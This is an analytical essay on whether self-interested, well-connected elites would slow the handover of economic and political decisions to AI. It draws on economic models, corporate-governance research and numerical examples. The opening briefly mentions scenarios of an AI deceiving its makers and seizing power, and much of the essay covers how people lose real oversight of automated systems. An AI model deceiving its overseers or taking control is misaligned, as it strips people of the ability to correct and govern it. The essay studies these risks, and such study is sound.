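# Interlocking elites as a brake on delegating control to AI systems

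## The hypothesis and the forecast it challenges

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Companies and governments hand over one decision after another, each time for an ordinary reason like cost or speed, until people have little say in how their societies run. This does not require the sudden event that most accounts of humanity losing control to AI describe, such as a system deceiving its makers and then seizing power.

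At present, though, company directors, partners in law firms, doctors, judges and senior officials make those decisions. AI systems would take over their posts, which gives them an obvious reason to say no, and they are better connected than most of the workers whom machines have threatened in the past. The brake hypothesis is that self-interested, connected elites will slow or reshape the handover of authority to AI.

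### The forecast, step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the forecast and set it out most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by explaining why institutions serve people. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives even autocrats some reason to educate the population and keep it reasonably content. Rulers whose governments are funded by oil instead have less reason to care what citizens think.

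AI could remove the need for people's work and cooperation. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may come to compete across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave people no obvious work to move into. Wages would stop being households' main source of money, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. A less visible loss would be a check on rulers, who have always had to reckon with the possibility that officials would bend a harsh rule or soldiers would refuse an order.

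All of this depends on somebody choosing to delegate, and the argument is that competition will push them to. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will, on this account, make slower and worse decisions than a rival that cedes control to AI systems. The rival can copy its systems for the price of computing power, while the cautious firm spends years training each expert. Employment law widens the gap, because minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes have few equivalents for AI. Governments face the same pressure from other governments. They also have a further reason to delegate, because AI systems, provided somebody controls them, do not build independent power bases or challenge authority on grounds of conscience, as human officials sometimes do.

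The last step is competitive displacement, the claim that people and organisations that refuse to hand decisions to AI lose their place to those that do. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to decision-makers at all levels, so the forecast already covers the elites of the brake hypothesis. The argument depends heavily on this step, because without it a prudent board or minister could resist the temptation to delegate that the earlier steps describe. Kulveit and colleagues support it by reasoning about incentives, and they do not estimate how large an advantage the delegating firm would need or how long a refuser could last. The size of the advantage matters because a company with costs 2% above its rival's may survive for decades, while one with costs 50% above probably will not.

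Nor do they expect law to settle the matter. They recommend rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they regard such rules mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and companies that grow rich on AI can spend part of the proceeds on changing the rules and public opinion. (Critics have contested several parts of the argument, including how much of it survives if AI systems reliably do what their owners want.)

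### Why the connections matter

Someone who accepts the brake hypothesis can agree with most of this forecast. The disagreement is about whether people who refuse to delegate control to AI systems will be displaced, which depends on whether they are alone in refusing.

Suppose the head of one insurance company insists that people set the premiums. If a rival lets an AI system set them and charges less, customers leave and the shareholders replace her. Her refusal changes who runs the company but not how the industry prices insurance. Now suppose the heads of all the large insurers refuse, the banks that might fund a newcomer have some of the same people on their boards, and the regulator requires a qualified person's signature on every price list. A newcomer with better software then has trouble raising money and cannot lawfully sell a policy. Actual industries lie somewhere between these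 two cases.

Sociologists call the simplest connection of this kind an interlocking directorate, or interlock, which forms when one person sits on the boards of two organisations. The inner circle consists of the few directors who sit on many large companies' boards and so connect most of these companies to one another. Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, describe a dense American network that began to form in the early 1900s and came to include nearly every major corporation, and they trace its decline. Murray and Jordan (2019), in *Sources of Continued Corporate Dominance*, reply that a stable inner circle of highly connected people remains, alongside a growing set of organisations in which business leaders work out common positions on policy. If Chu and Davis are right, the brake in American business has lost some of the interlocks that give the hypothesis its name.

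Shared directors are only one source of blocking power. A gatekeeper is a person whose consent an organisation needs before it can adopt a technology, such as a hospital's head of radiology or a partner who votes on a law firm's budget. A reserved activity is a task that the law allows only licensed people, or only human beings, to perform. American rules against the unauthorised practice of law, for example, forbid unlicensed people to give others legal advice, even free of charge. Reserved activities reverse the asymmetry that Kulveit and colleagues describe in employment law, because they place the legal burden on whoever wants to do without the human.

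### Who has proposed it

Coyote Blog's *What If The Hand Loom Weavers Were Children of the Nobility?* (July 2025) states the idea most plainly. The blogger had overheard a family of Yale graduates at a restaurant worrying about what AI would do to their children's careers. The blogger observes that the people whom machines displaced in the nineteenth century were essentially powerless, whereas lawyers and doctors have power and have organised before to block competitors and protect their pay.

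The post's main example is American television. Local stations existed because a signal carried only 50 to 75 miles. Satellites and streaming removed that limit, yet by the blogger's account federal law still requires a national service to carry each network through its local affiliates, so YouTube TV has to gather feeds from 235 stations to offer NBC. Members of Congress depend on those stations for publicity and leave the rule alone. The example is suggestive but narrow evidence for a brake. The stations have outlasted the technical reason for their existence, at customers' expense, but few professions have that sort of influence over every legislator. Coyote Blog also quotes another writer who expects the bar, the medical boards and the accountants' associations to fight fiercely, but calls the fight "doomed to fail" because governments will not be able to afford human medicine.

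A December 2025 post, *Lawyers are uniquely well placed to resist AI job automation*, applies the idea to lawyers, who do work that AI can increasingly do and who also draft and guide the laws that could forbid AI from doing it. The post predicts that any protective statute would cover several professions and be presented as something other than self-defence. An example added in March 2026 is a New York Senate bill, then on its way to a full vote, that would make companies that deploy chatbots liable for "substantive" advice in licensed professions. The bill groups lawyers with 13 other occupations under the heading of consumer protection. This fits the prediction, though the post counts the bill as only mild evidence.

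Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of revolutions and civil wars, approaches the question through social power. Between 1900 and 1960 the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million with almost no social disruption, because horses have no power. American men without college degrees had some power, but did badly. AI now threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and social connections to organise. Turchin, however, predicts upheaval, led by people such as indebted law graduates who cannot find the careers they trained for and become "counter-elites", leaders of movements against the existing order. Such people can start a revolution, but they do not hold positions that would let them refuse to adopt AI systems. His argument supports the claim that educated people can act together, but offers little evidence on whether the partners and directors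 already in place would slow the delegation of control to AI.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues' forecast includes feedback that reinforces the loss of control but leaves out feedback that would hinder it, above all organised resistance. He cites the machine-breakers of the 1810s and the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023. He suggests that the skilled professionals whom AI now affects may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were, but grants that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also imagines an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on the technology's expansion, which on his account could include directors and senior partners.

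*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the related question of why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost power themselves. Each of these writers offers part of the brake hypothesis, but no single work appears to both state it in full and test it, so the case for it has to draw on research done for other purposes.

### Keeping the title and keeping control

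Suppose a shop manager receives a staff rota from software every Friday. Under company rules, she decides who works when, and the rota takes effect only once she signs it. In two years she has never changed a rota, because she has no time to check the forecasts behind it and would have to justify any change to head office. She has formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. But real authority, effective control over the outcome regardless of who holds that right, has passed to the software and to whoever sets its targets.

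Her record of agreement does not prove this by itself, because she would still be in control if she checked each rota and found it sensible. Whether she is in control depends on what happens when she would have chosen differently.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in 1997, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to AI. Whoever controls information and initiative gains real authority, so a system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers still give final approval. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the point to governments, where people keep their votes and offices while automated processes determine the outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar future for politicians, who would still ostensibly decide but would rely on AI systems to tell them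 what to legislate, how to word it and what the existing law is.

One problem for the brake hypothesis is that elites may care most about salary, rank and the right to sign, all of which they could keep while AI systems took over the substance of their work. A law that requires a human signature, for example, protects the signer's job whether or not the signer reads the document. Evidence that professionals have kept their posts therefore supports the hypothesis less than it seems to.

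### Four conditions

For the brake to work, four things have to be true at once:

1. Felt threat: the people who hold the posts see delegation to AI as a danger to their own position, and not only to their subordinates'.
2. Veto: they can actually stop or alter the handover, which takes real authority as well as the formal kind.
3. Common action: enough of them refuse together, even where each would gain by giving way.
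4. No bypass: customers, investors, new firms and foreign rivals cannot easily get the same work done without them.

We assess evidence from economic models, histories, field data and experiments against these four conditions. Few studies address all four, and a finding that supports one may not support the others.

Elites may not even feel threatened by AI. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey, 65% of lawyers saw AI as a threat or somewhat of a threat, up from earlier results. But that figure includes lawyers who see only somewhat of a threat, and the worry seems to be about jobs rather than about who makes decisions. Lawyers also expect AI to save them five hours a week, so they may want to use it even if they fear it. Fortune (2026), drawing on Wall Street research, calls the vulnerable elite a myth and reports that AI has so far rewarded almost exactly the people who were already doing well.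 If directors and senior partners see their own situation that way, most of them have no motive to slow the delegation of control to AI.

Collective action is difficult, as a commenter on the post about lawyers explained. Lawyers as a group might like to ban AI from legal research, but each has a strong incentive to use it secretly, and a ban would be hard to enforce. Owners and managers may also have different interests. An owner can gain from replacing the manager whose consent the change requires, just as a ruler can gain from replacing an official who sometimes refuses.

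People can also bypass elites who refuse to delegate to AI. Clients can take their legal questions to a chatbot, and American law allows them to represent themselves in court. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies because the deals close faster. Elites who united in refusing to automate would keep their old firms but lose business. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs made their fortunes from factories rather than estates, and they did not need a landowner's consent.

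## Economic theory: when incumbents block a technology

When industrialisation began, the English landed aristocracy controlled Parliament but made little effort to stop the factories. Landed elites in Russia and Austria-Hungary did obstruct industry, and their empires had far fewer railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 km and the Russian empire 501 km. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explained the difference by arguing that incumbents block a technology when it threatens their hold on power, but rarely when it threatens only their income.

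### Losing money and losing power

The usual explanation had been that a monopolist who stands to lose money from a rival's new machine uses its influence to keep the machine out. Acemoglu and Robinson saw two problems with this. People who stood to lose only money have rarely stopped a major change, and the best-known group that tried, the Luddites, failed. Also, a group strong enough to ban a technology should be able to allow it and take a share of the proceeds, which could leave the group richer than a ban would.

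That bargain breaks down if the technology also shifts power. Once factory owners can outvote the landlords, nobody can make them keep a promise to compensate the landlords. The people with reason to block a technology are therefore those who hold power and expect to lose it because of the technology. People without power cannot block it, and people who expect to keep their power have little reason to, because they can collect their share later. America's local television stations seem to belong to this last group, since streaming went ahead and they kept a compulsory place in it.

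In the model, a monopolist controls the government, and a rival has a better way of making the same product. The monopolist can spend an amount C to keep the rival out, or let the rival in and tax it. Blocking leaves the monopolist in power with probability q. Letting the rival in leaves it in power with probability s, which is no higher than q and may be much lower. In slightly simplified notation, the monopolist blocks if

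(q − s) × P + M − s × X > C

where P is the value of holding power, M is the monopoly profit that blocking preserves, and X is the most that a tax on the rival could raise. The first term is the expected loss of power, and it disappears if the monopolist is equally safe either way. X grows with the quality of the new technology, so a better technology gives a secure ruler more reason to admit it. A ruler certain to stay in power whatever happens would never block a technology good enough for X to exceed M.

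Directors and doctors cannot tax a rival. The nearest thing they have to such a tax is ownership. A partner in a law firm takes a share of whatever AI saves the firm, whereas a salaried department head may get none of it. If the model carries over, the department head should resist harder than a partner whose position is equally at risk. The model also assumes that incumbents can block a technology at a known cost, which may not be true of directors and professionals.

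Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the railway figures this way. In Britain the House of Lords protected landed interests until after 1906, and in Germany the Junkers, the landed nobility, allied themselves with industrialists and later won protection for their produce. Both groups expected to stay in power. The Russian and Habsburg elites had more to lose because they still lived off an almost unreformed feudal system, and their absolute monarchies had too little popular support to adapt easily to an industrial society. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that Habsburg rulers came to see railways "as carriers of the dreaded revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson call their account speculative, and a comparison of four countries that differed in many other ways cannot show whether it is right.

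The British case is a problem for the brake hypothesis. The landowners were confident of keeping power but eventually lost it. An elite that can block a technology may not do so if the threat to its position takes decades to appear.

### Security and competition

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that rulers who fear being replaced block innovations because innovations often erode the advantages of incumbency. They call this motive the political replacement effect. Their main result is that blocking is unlikely when political competition is either very weak or very strong.

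Rulers block a technology when they are secure enough to refuse it and stay in power, but might lose power if they allow it. Very secure rulers have no need to block it, because it barely changes their chances of staying. If rulers face strong competition, they cannot risk blocking it, because a challenger who offers progress will push them out.

Foreign threats have much the same effect as domestic competition. After the Decembrist revolt of 1825, Russian governments opposed industrial development because they thought it might lead to social and political change. They reversed this policy after defeat in the Crimean War showed how vulnerable a technologically backward country was. A foreign competitor or a takeover bid might have a similar effect on a company's board.

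Inefficiency does not always bring defeat, though. *Leave it to losers* (Tucker, 2013) contrasts this approach with that of the sociologist Charles Tilly, who explained the fate of European states by how much capital and coercive power they had accumulated. On that view, a rich but inefficient state can defeat a poorer and more efficient one. Large companies may have similar protection. An insurer with deep reserves and millions of customers could refuse AI for years before a cheaper rival put its directors' jobs at risk.

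Tucker also complains that Acemoglu's models "appear to point in every direction at once", since some explain events by the accommodation of political losers and others by revolution. The complaint has some force against a theory that predicts no blocking when elites are very secure or when they face very strong competition. A historian can make almost any case fit by deciding afterwards how threatened the elite must have felt. A fair test would measure incumbents' security before they choose whether to block. It would count against the theory if very secure elites blocked as often as moderately threatened ones, or if elites under the strongest competition blocked most.

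### One incumbent's choice

The same reasoning applies to a single manager, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that the head of pricing at an insurance company must decide whether to hand pricing over to an AI system. Her post is worth R to her, and she has probability q0 of keeping it if nothing changes. Handing over lowers that probability to qA but brings her a share of the gain, g, perhaps as a bonus. Refusing carries an added risk, k, that she loses the post because rivals have adopted AI and taken the company's customers. She refuses if

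(q0 − k − qA) × R > g

Suppose the incumbent values her post at R = 10 and would gain a bonus of g = 1 from handing over control. Her chance of keeping the post is q0 = 0.9 if she refuses and qA = 0.6 if she hands over. With no added risk from rivals (k = 0), refusing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her and handing over is worth 0.6 × 10 + 1 = 7, so she refuses. If rivals reduce her chance of keeping the post after a refusal by k = 0.2, both options are worth 7. She therefore refuses only while k is below 0.2, even though she values the post at ten times the bonus and, without the added risk from rivals, handing over would raise her chance of losing it from 10% to 40%.

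Changing the probabilities reproduces the pattern that Acemoglu and Robinson found for rulers:

| Her situation | q0 | qA | k | Value of refusing | Value of handing over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very secure | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 | 9.8 | 10.5 | Hands over |
| At risk from AI, weak competition | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 7.0 | Refuses |
| At risk from AI, strong competition | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 7.0 | Hands over |

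Owners can also buy her consent with any share above 3, which makes her agree even without competition. Owners who expect to gain far more than that can easily afford it. A promise of a future role may not persuade her, because she has little means of enforcing it once she has handed over pricing. Payment in advance avoids this problem. A departing executive can often get such a payment, whereas landlords facing an industrial revolution could not get one for their political power.

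The result depends heavily on what she counts as keeping her post. If the company lets her keep the title, the salary and the right to sign, qA might be 0.88. She then loses only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 from the handover and agrees to it without pressure from rivals. She would still refuse if what she values is setting the prices herself.

Breaking the handover into small steps makes no difference by itself, because it divides her gain along with her risk. But it may matter in practice, since she can see a bonus sooner than a slight loss of security. The British landowners seem to have made this kind of mistake.

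The calculation assumes that she estimates these risks roughly correctly and acts on them. If managers in sheltered companies accepted AI as readily as equally threatened managers in companies facing fierce competition, k would not have the effect the calculation assumes.

### What ties between firms add

The added risk k depends on what other companies do. Suppose k is 0.05 while every rival refuses, but rises to 0.4 as soon as one of them hands pricing to AI. By the table above, the head of pricing refuses when k is 0.05 and gives way when it is 0.4, so each company's refusal depends on all the others refusing too.

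If five rival firms each refuse with probability 0.76 and choose independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.76⁵, or about 25%. If they are so closely tied that they always choose alike, the chance is 76%. On average 3.8 firms refuse in both cases, so the ties leave each firm's reluctance unchanged but make it less likely that a lone adopter breaks an otherwise unanimous refusal.

Choosing alike can also lead all five firms to adopt. The chance of that is 24% when they choose alike, compared with less than 0.1% when they choose independently. Directors who follow one another's lead could therefore speed up the handover as easily as slow it down. Which happens depends on what the connected people want, and we can't infer that from the number of connections.

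A new sixth firm with no ties to the others and no pricing department to protect would make a unanimous refusal much less likely. If it refuses with probability 0.1, the chance that all six refuse is less than 8%, however closely the first five agree. A licensing rule or a bank's refusal to lend might keep the newcomer out, but shared directors among the established firms would not.

Ties also have to do more than align opinions if the first firm to adopt gains a lot. Suppose a lone adopter wins so many customers that the manager's share rises from 1 to 4. Handing over control is now worth 10 to her and refusing is worth 8.5, even if she is certain that every rival will refuse. She would hold back only if somebody could punish her, such as a lender that could withdraw credit or a professional body that could expel her. American antitrust law limits when competing companies can share directors,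 so this pressure would often have to come through third parties.

### Approvers who stall

Managers have options besides refusing or consenting. *Selling Self-Disruptive Technologies*, a February 2026 working paper by Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School, describes some of them (summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma*). They define a self-disruptive technology as one that improves an organisation's performance while eroding the authority, discretion or legitimacy of the role that has to approve it.

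They distinguish three ways in which this happens. In role compression, the manager's work shrinks from deciding to monitoring. A control shift moves discretion elsewhere, such as to an analytics team or an algorithm. Span erosion reduces the manager's influence over people, budgets or processes without changing their formal position. For example, a procurement manager might delay a tool that clearly cuts costs because it centralises the decisions that gave her influence. Resistance from managers like her may outweigh a strong business case, and the result can be symbolic adoption, in which staff praise the new system but carry on as before. Narayandas traces the habit back to the first sales software, according to HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*. Salespeople refused to enter their data because they feared exposing how they actually won deals.

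This supports the claim that approvers feel threatened, but Narayandas and Zhang also recommend ways around the problem. They advise companies to redefine managers' roles around higher-level judgment, give them the right to override the system, present the technology as an aid, commit to finding them future roles, and have senior executives take over some of the accountability. The measures are meant to work together, because a manager who can override the software but no longer does the core work may still feel useless.

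In the earlier calculation, most of these measures raise qA without changing what the software does. If they work, the brake is easy to release, because a manager given a more impressive job description and an override button may approve a system she would otherwise have stalled.

Narayandas and Zhang assume that the approver can delay a purchase and that her professional identity matters to her separately from her pay. Both assumptions can be tested. If managers approved tools that threatened their own discretion as readily as tools that threatened only their subordinates' discretion, the idea of a self-disruptive technology would explain little. And if a pay rise persuaded them as well as a protected role did, the theory would not need identity.

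Insiders have less power in the model in *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies*. Opponents of a radical technology can lower the firm's overall performance, but they can't stop the technology by destroying its value. An owner who expects to gain 10 from AI and lose 3 to half-hearted work would presumably go ahead. Managers can probably also do less damage as the system takes over more of their work, so this kind of resistance would be weakest late in the handover. Company records could help distinguish the two accounts, because a firm whose managers have a veto should end up without the technology, while one whose managers can only work half-heartedly should have the technology but get disappointing results.

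### Rights without information

An override right is formal authority. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, show that whether such a right brings real authority depends on who is informed.

In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project and an agent makes proposals. The projects look identical at first, and at least one would be very damaging. Each party can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent succeeds, she approves the agent's proposal, since she might pick a damaging project if she chose blindly. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead.

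Suppose a director can study one proposal in five, while her staff understand nine in ten. Her choice prevails 20% of the time. The staff's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, and in the remaining 8% nobody understands the proposal and nothing is done. She could overrule her staff every time, but they have real authority over most decisions because she rarely knows enough to want something different.

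The better the agent is, the less reason she has to study the proposals. At the margin, the benefit of investigating is (1 − αe) × B, where B is what her favourite project is worth to her and α is the fraction of B she can expect from the agent's favourite. With a mediocre agent (α = 0.5 and e = 0.5), the benefit is 75% of B. With a capable and trustworthy one (0.9 for both), it is 19%. If the agent is an AI system, each improvement gives the overseer a good reason to check less, and she may no longer know what to object to by the time she wants to refuse something.

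Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that move real authority downwards, including overload and urgent deadlines. Company directors who wait for the annual report to get involved usually have no choice but to approve it. Aghion and Tirole also describe a chain in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny. Some of the people in the brake hypothesis may therefore have had little real authority to lose before AI arrived.

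One part of the model supports keeping people in control. Organisations delegate partly because human subordinates put in less effort when they expect to be overruled. Overruling an AI system does not have this effect on the system, so a company can keep the final decision without that loss, although the staff who build and run the system may still get discouraged.

Aghion and Tirole point out that the finding that an uninformed principal has no control also depends on the basic model's assumption that she would rather accept any of the serious proposals than do nothing. If one of them would harm her, and the agent can prove which one, she can withhold approval until the agent has ruled it out. Her right to decide then has some value even though she knows little. This suggests that vetoes should last longest where doing nothing is tolerable. A hospital can keep reading scans the old way while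 it waits for evidence, but a trading desk loses trades by waiting.

Researchers could test the central claim, that a shortage of information keeps managers from exercising control, by giving some managers more time and fewer cases. The claim would be wrong if those managers overruled their advisers no more often than overloaded colleagues did, even when the managers' and advisers' interests clearly differed.

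### A chief executive with a private adviser

A board depends on its chief executive for information, much as the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model depends on her agent. Ferreira and Li's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) models what happens when the chief executive can consult an AI system instead of the board.

Their chief executive looks for deals and has to assess them. When she cannot assess one, she can ask the board, whose directors are good at it. But asking reveals that she was stuck, and a tough board will replace her. Shareholders want her to ask, so they deliberately choose a board that is not always tough. If π is the probability that the board turns out to be tough, she asks for help only if

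π ≤ (h × w) / B

where h is the chance that the board solves the problem, w is her bonus for success and B is what keeping her job is worth to her. An AI system that can solve a fraction κ of the problems that defeat her gives her an alternative, and the limit falls to (h − κ) × w / B. To keep her talking, shareholders must choose a friendlier board.

The effect can be large. In Ferreira and Li's example, a board solves 60% of the problems brought to it and an AI system solves 20%. Given their other values, the best probability of a tough board drops from 50% to about 28% once shareholders have also adjusted the chief executive's bonus. She becomes harder to dismiss but is no better off, because her pay falls to match. Shareholders are worse off because they keep some chief executives they would do better to replace.

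All of this happens even if she never replaces the board's advice with the system's. In the model she still asks the directors because their advice is better, but shareholders have to choose a softer board because she has the option of not asking. AI that improves her own skills also leads to a softer board, because she then needs a smaller bonus to make an effort, and the smaller bonus gives her less reason to seek help. In this case the firm gains overall, since she does her job better.

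Giving directors AI tools of their own helps only partly. If the tools make directors better advisers, shareholders can safely appoint a tougher board, but only if the tools help directors clearly more than AI helps the chief executive. Tools that let directors discover problems independently make no difference in the model, because the chief executive was already telling them about those problems. Ferreira doubts that progress will favour boards. In ECGI's *AI in the Boardroom*, he points out that chief executives use AI daily while most independent directors serve part-time. In his example, a chief executive considering an acquisition already has rapid summaries and scenarios from AI, so she may see less need to involve directors early, and they then see less of how she reaches the decision.

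For the brake hypothesis, this means that a body with the formal power to stop a handover of control to AI could become weaker before anyone proposes one. The chief executive also becomes more secure, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a very secure incumbent has little reason to block a technology. The model cannot show whether she would then delegate her own decisions, because Ferreira and Li assume that AI cannot take over her whole job. They also assume that the firm cannot deny her access to AI and that her use of it is private, which rules out a board veto over that use.

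Two further assumptions matter. The first is that the board still gives better advice than AI does. If AI gave better advice, the chief executive would have no reason to consult the directors, even if the board were friendlier. The second is that severance pay is limited. Without a limit, shareholders could compensate her for the risk of dismissal and keep a fully independent board, if replacing weak chief executives was worth more to them than the job was to her.

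Ferreira and Li predict that where chief executives use more AI, boards will become less independent and dismiss them less often, and incentive pay will be lower. Comparing companies would not test this, because AI that makes the whole workforce more productive could change the board for unrelated reasons. A test needs an event that changed chief executives' use of AI without directly affecting the rest of the firm. If greater use then led to more independent boards and more frequent dismissals, the evidence would contradict the model.

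## Studies of shared directors: what they spread and what they protect

Boards that share a director tend to make some of the same decisions, and researchers have been trying to find out why since the 1980s. They have studied decisions such as takeover defences, acquisitions and tax avoidance. Delegation to AI is harder to study this way because companies rarely announce when they start letting software set prices. The implications of this research for AI depend on whether the directors were protecting their positions or copying one another.

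### The poison pill

A hostile bidder can go around a company's board by making a tender offer directly to shareholders for their shares. A poison pill defends against this by letting every other shareholder buy new shares very cheaply once the bidder owns more than a set fraction of the company. If a bidder holds 20 of a company's 100 shares and the other shareholders buy one new share for each share they hold, the bidder's stake drops from 20% to 11%. The bidder then has to win over the directors or get shareholders to replace them.

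American law gives a board no formal role in a tender offer. Catan (2017), in *The Insignificance of Clear Day Poison Pills*, explains that the poison pill gave sitting directors an effective veto over such offers, and that they could adopt a pill at very short notice without asking shareholders.

Gerald Davis (1991), in *Agents Without Principles?*, studied how the poison pill, a takeover defense, spread through the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. The best predictor of whether a company adopted a pill was how many ties it had to companies that already had one. Chu and Davis report that one such tie raised the rate of adoption by about 60%. With three ties the rate more than doubled, and with six it was about 2.5 times the rate for a company with none. Ties beyond six had no further effect. A director who had already voted for a pill elsewhere could presumably tell colleagues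 how it worked and how investors had reacted.

In *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s*, Davis and Henrich Greve (1997) compared the poison pill with the golden parachute, a contract that pays executives a large sum if they lose their jobs after a takeover. The pill spread quickly through shared directors, while parachutes spread slowly among companies in the same area. Both served insiders, so self-interest alone does not explain why the pill spread faster. The parachute also works against a brake on giving up control, because it pays executives to accept losing their jobs.

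### Protection or imitation

Directors who wanted to keep bidders out could have learned from one another how to use the poison pill, or they could have adopted it simply because respectable boards had one. If directors merely copy one another, they could spread the use of AI as easily as a refusal to use it.

Catan's observation about short notice counts somewhat in favour of imitation. If a board can adopt a pill within days of a bid, it gains little protection by adopting one beforehand. (The earliest adopters had a better reason, because they could not yet be sure that the courts would uphold the pill.)

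Directors who voted for poison pills may not have been protecting themselves either. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry find in *The Consequences to Directors of Deploying Poison Pills* that adopting a pill harmed directors' later careers. The harm was greater when the company had been doing well, so poor results do not explain it. To rule out other explanations, they use cases where a director's colleagues also sat on boards in other industries that had adopted pills. These connections make adoption more likely for reasons unrelated to the director's own company.

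An outside director who approved a poison pill was therefore helping the company's managers even though it somewhat hurt her own prospects. She may not have foreseen that harm, or she may have felt loyal to the chief executive. The brake hypothesis requires someone who both feels threatened and has a veto, but in this case the directors were voting to protect managers who felt threatened.

Richard Benton's work gives better evidence of protection because it looks at boards that refused shareholders' demands. Shareholders in American companies can submit proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, for example to change how the company pays its chief executive or to remove a takeover defence. These votes are only advisory, so a board can ignore a proposal that passes. Benton (2017), in *Can corporate leaders work together to rebuff activists?*, found that when the network was at its height,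 well-connected companies were much less likely than others to carry out proposals that had passed, even though activists targeted them more often. These boards may also have been copying one another, but they would have been copying a refusal to give up power, which is close to what the brake requires.

An earlier study by Benton followed companies through 2006 and found that shared directors helped managers keep control. Large institutional investors can normally pressure a board by voting their shares, but this pressure had less effect at well-connected companies. Benton also says, as reported by Ciciora (2016) in *Corporate board 'interlocks' lead to managerial entrenchment*, that directors from companies that favour managers cluster closely together, and that these companies appoint directors from similarly run companies. Entrenched chief executives may therefore help create these ties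 as well as benefit from them.

Benton reports that the protection disappeared as the network broke up after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, as one would expect if the ties had provided it. But Congress also tightened the rules on corporate accounting and governance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and investors were watching directors more closely. Either change could have made boards more responsive, whether or not they shared directors. To separate these causes, researchers would need to study ties that broke for reasons unrelated to how the companies were run.

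### Ties that end on a birthday

When a director who sits on two boards reaches a mandatory retirement age, the companies lose their tie regardless of their plans. In 2023, 69% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, set such an age, usually 70, 72 or 75. *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions* (Shi, 2025) used these retirements to measure the ties' effects.

Bill Campbell, a Silicon Valley executive, sat on the boards of both Intuit and Apple. Intuit paid its first dividend in late 2011, and Apple paid its first in 17 years a few quarters later. Campbell may have carried the idea from one board to the other, or two companies with plenty of cash may have reached the same conclusion separately. One case cannot show which explanation is right. But if shared directors spread such ideas, data on thousands of pairs of companies should show that they copy each other less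 after their shared director retires.

Shi followed 39,951 pairs of American companies between 1994 and 2023, each linked by exactly one shared director at a time. Companies sometimes bend their retirement rules (Boeing raised its limit from 65 to 70 in 2021 to keep its chief executive), so Shi used the most common retirement age, 72, for everyone. Once the shared director passed 72, the chance that the two companies were still linked fell by about 9.5 percentage points.

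The effect of a tie is roughly the drop in copying at that age divided by the drop in surviving ties. For first dividends, a drop of about 0.026 percentage points in copying divided by 0.095 gives an effect of 0.27 points. Shi counted a company as copying if it took the same action within 16 quarters of the other, and applied the method to eight actions:

| Action | Average rate of copying per quarter | Estimated effect of a tie (percentage points) | Distinguishable from zero? |
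|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a dividend | 0.05% | 0.27 | Yes |
| Raising a dividend by 20% or more | 0.6% | 1.01 | Weakly |
| Issuing new shares | 0.7% | 0.64 | Weakly |
| Splitting each share into several | 0.2% | 1.07 | Yes |
| Cutting a dividend by 20% or more | 0.1% | 0.25 | No |
| Buying back shares | 1.6% | 0.17 | No |
| Ending a dividend | 0.03% | 0.04 | No |
| Merging several shares into one | 0.05% | 0.05 | No |

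The two weaker results are fragile. Both lose statistical significance when Shi adds ages 70 and 75 to the method. Shi also checked whether linked companies simply take more action of every kind. For the most part they do not, but they do make large dividend changes more often in both directions, so the result for dividend increases may not reflect copying at all. The results for first dividends and share splits hold up better, although the different retirement ages give inconsistent answers for share splits once 75 is included. (Reaching 75 does little by itself to predict the end of a tie.)

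The estimated effects are very large relative to the average rates. For copying a first dividend, the estimated effect of a tie is 0.27 percentage points, more than five times the average rate. That is too large to describe a typical pair. Pairs had a live tie in about half of the quarters in the data, so even if all the copying happened in those quarters, the rate among linked pairs could not exceed about 0.1%. As Shi notes, the method measures the effect only for pairs whose tie depended on the director's age.

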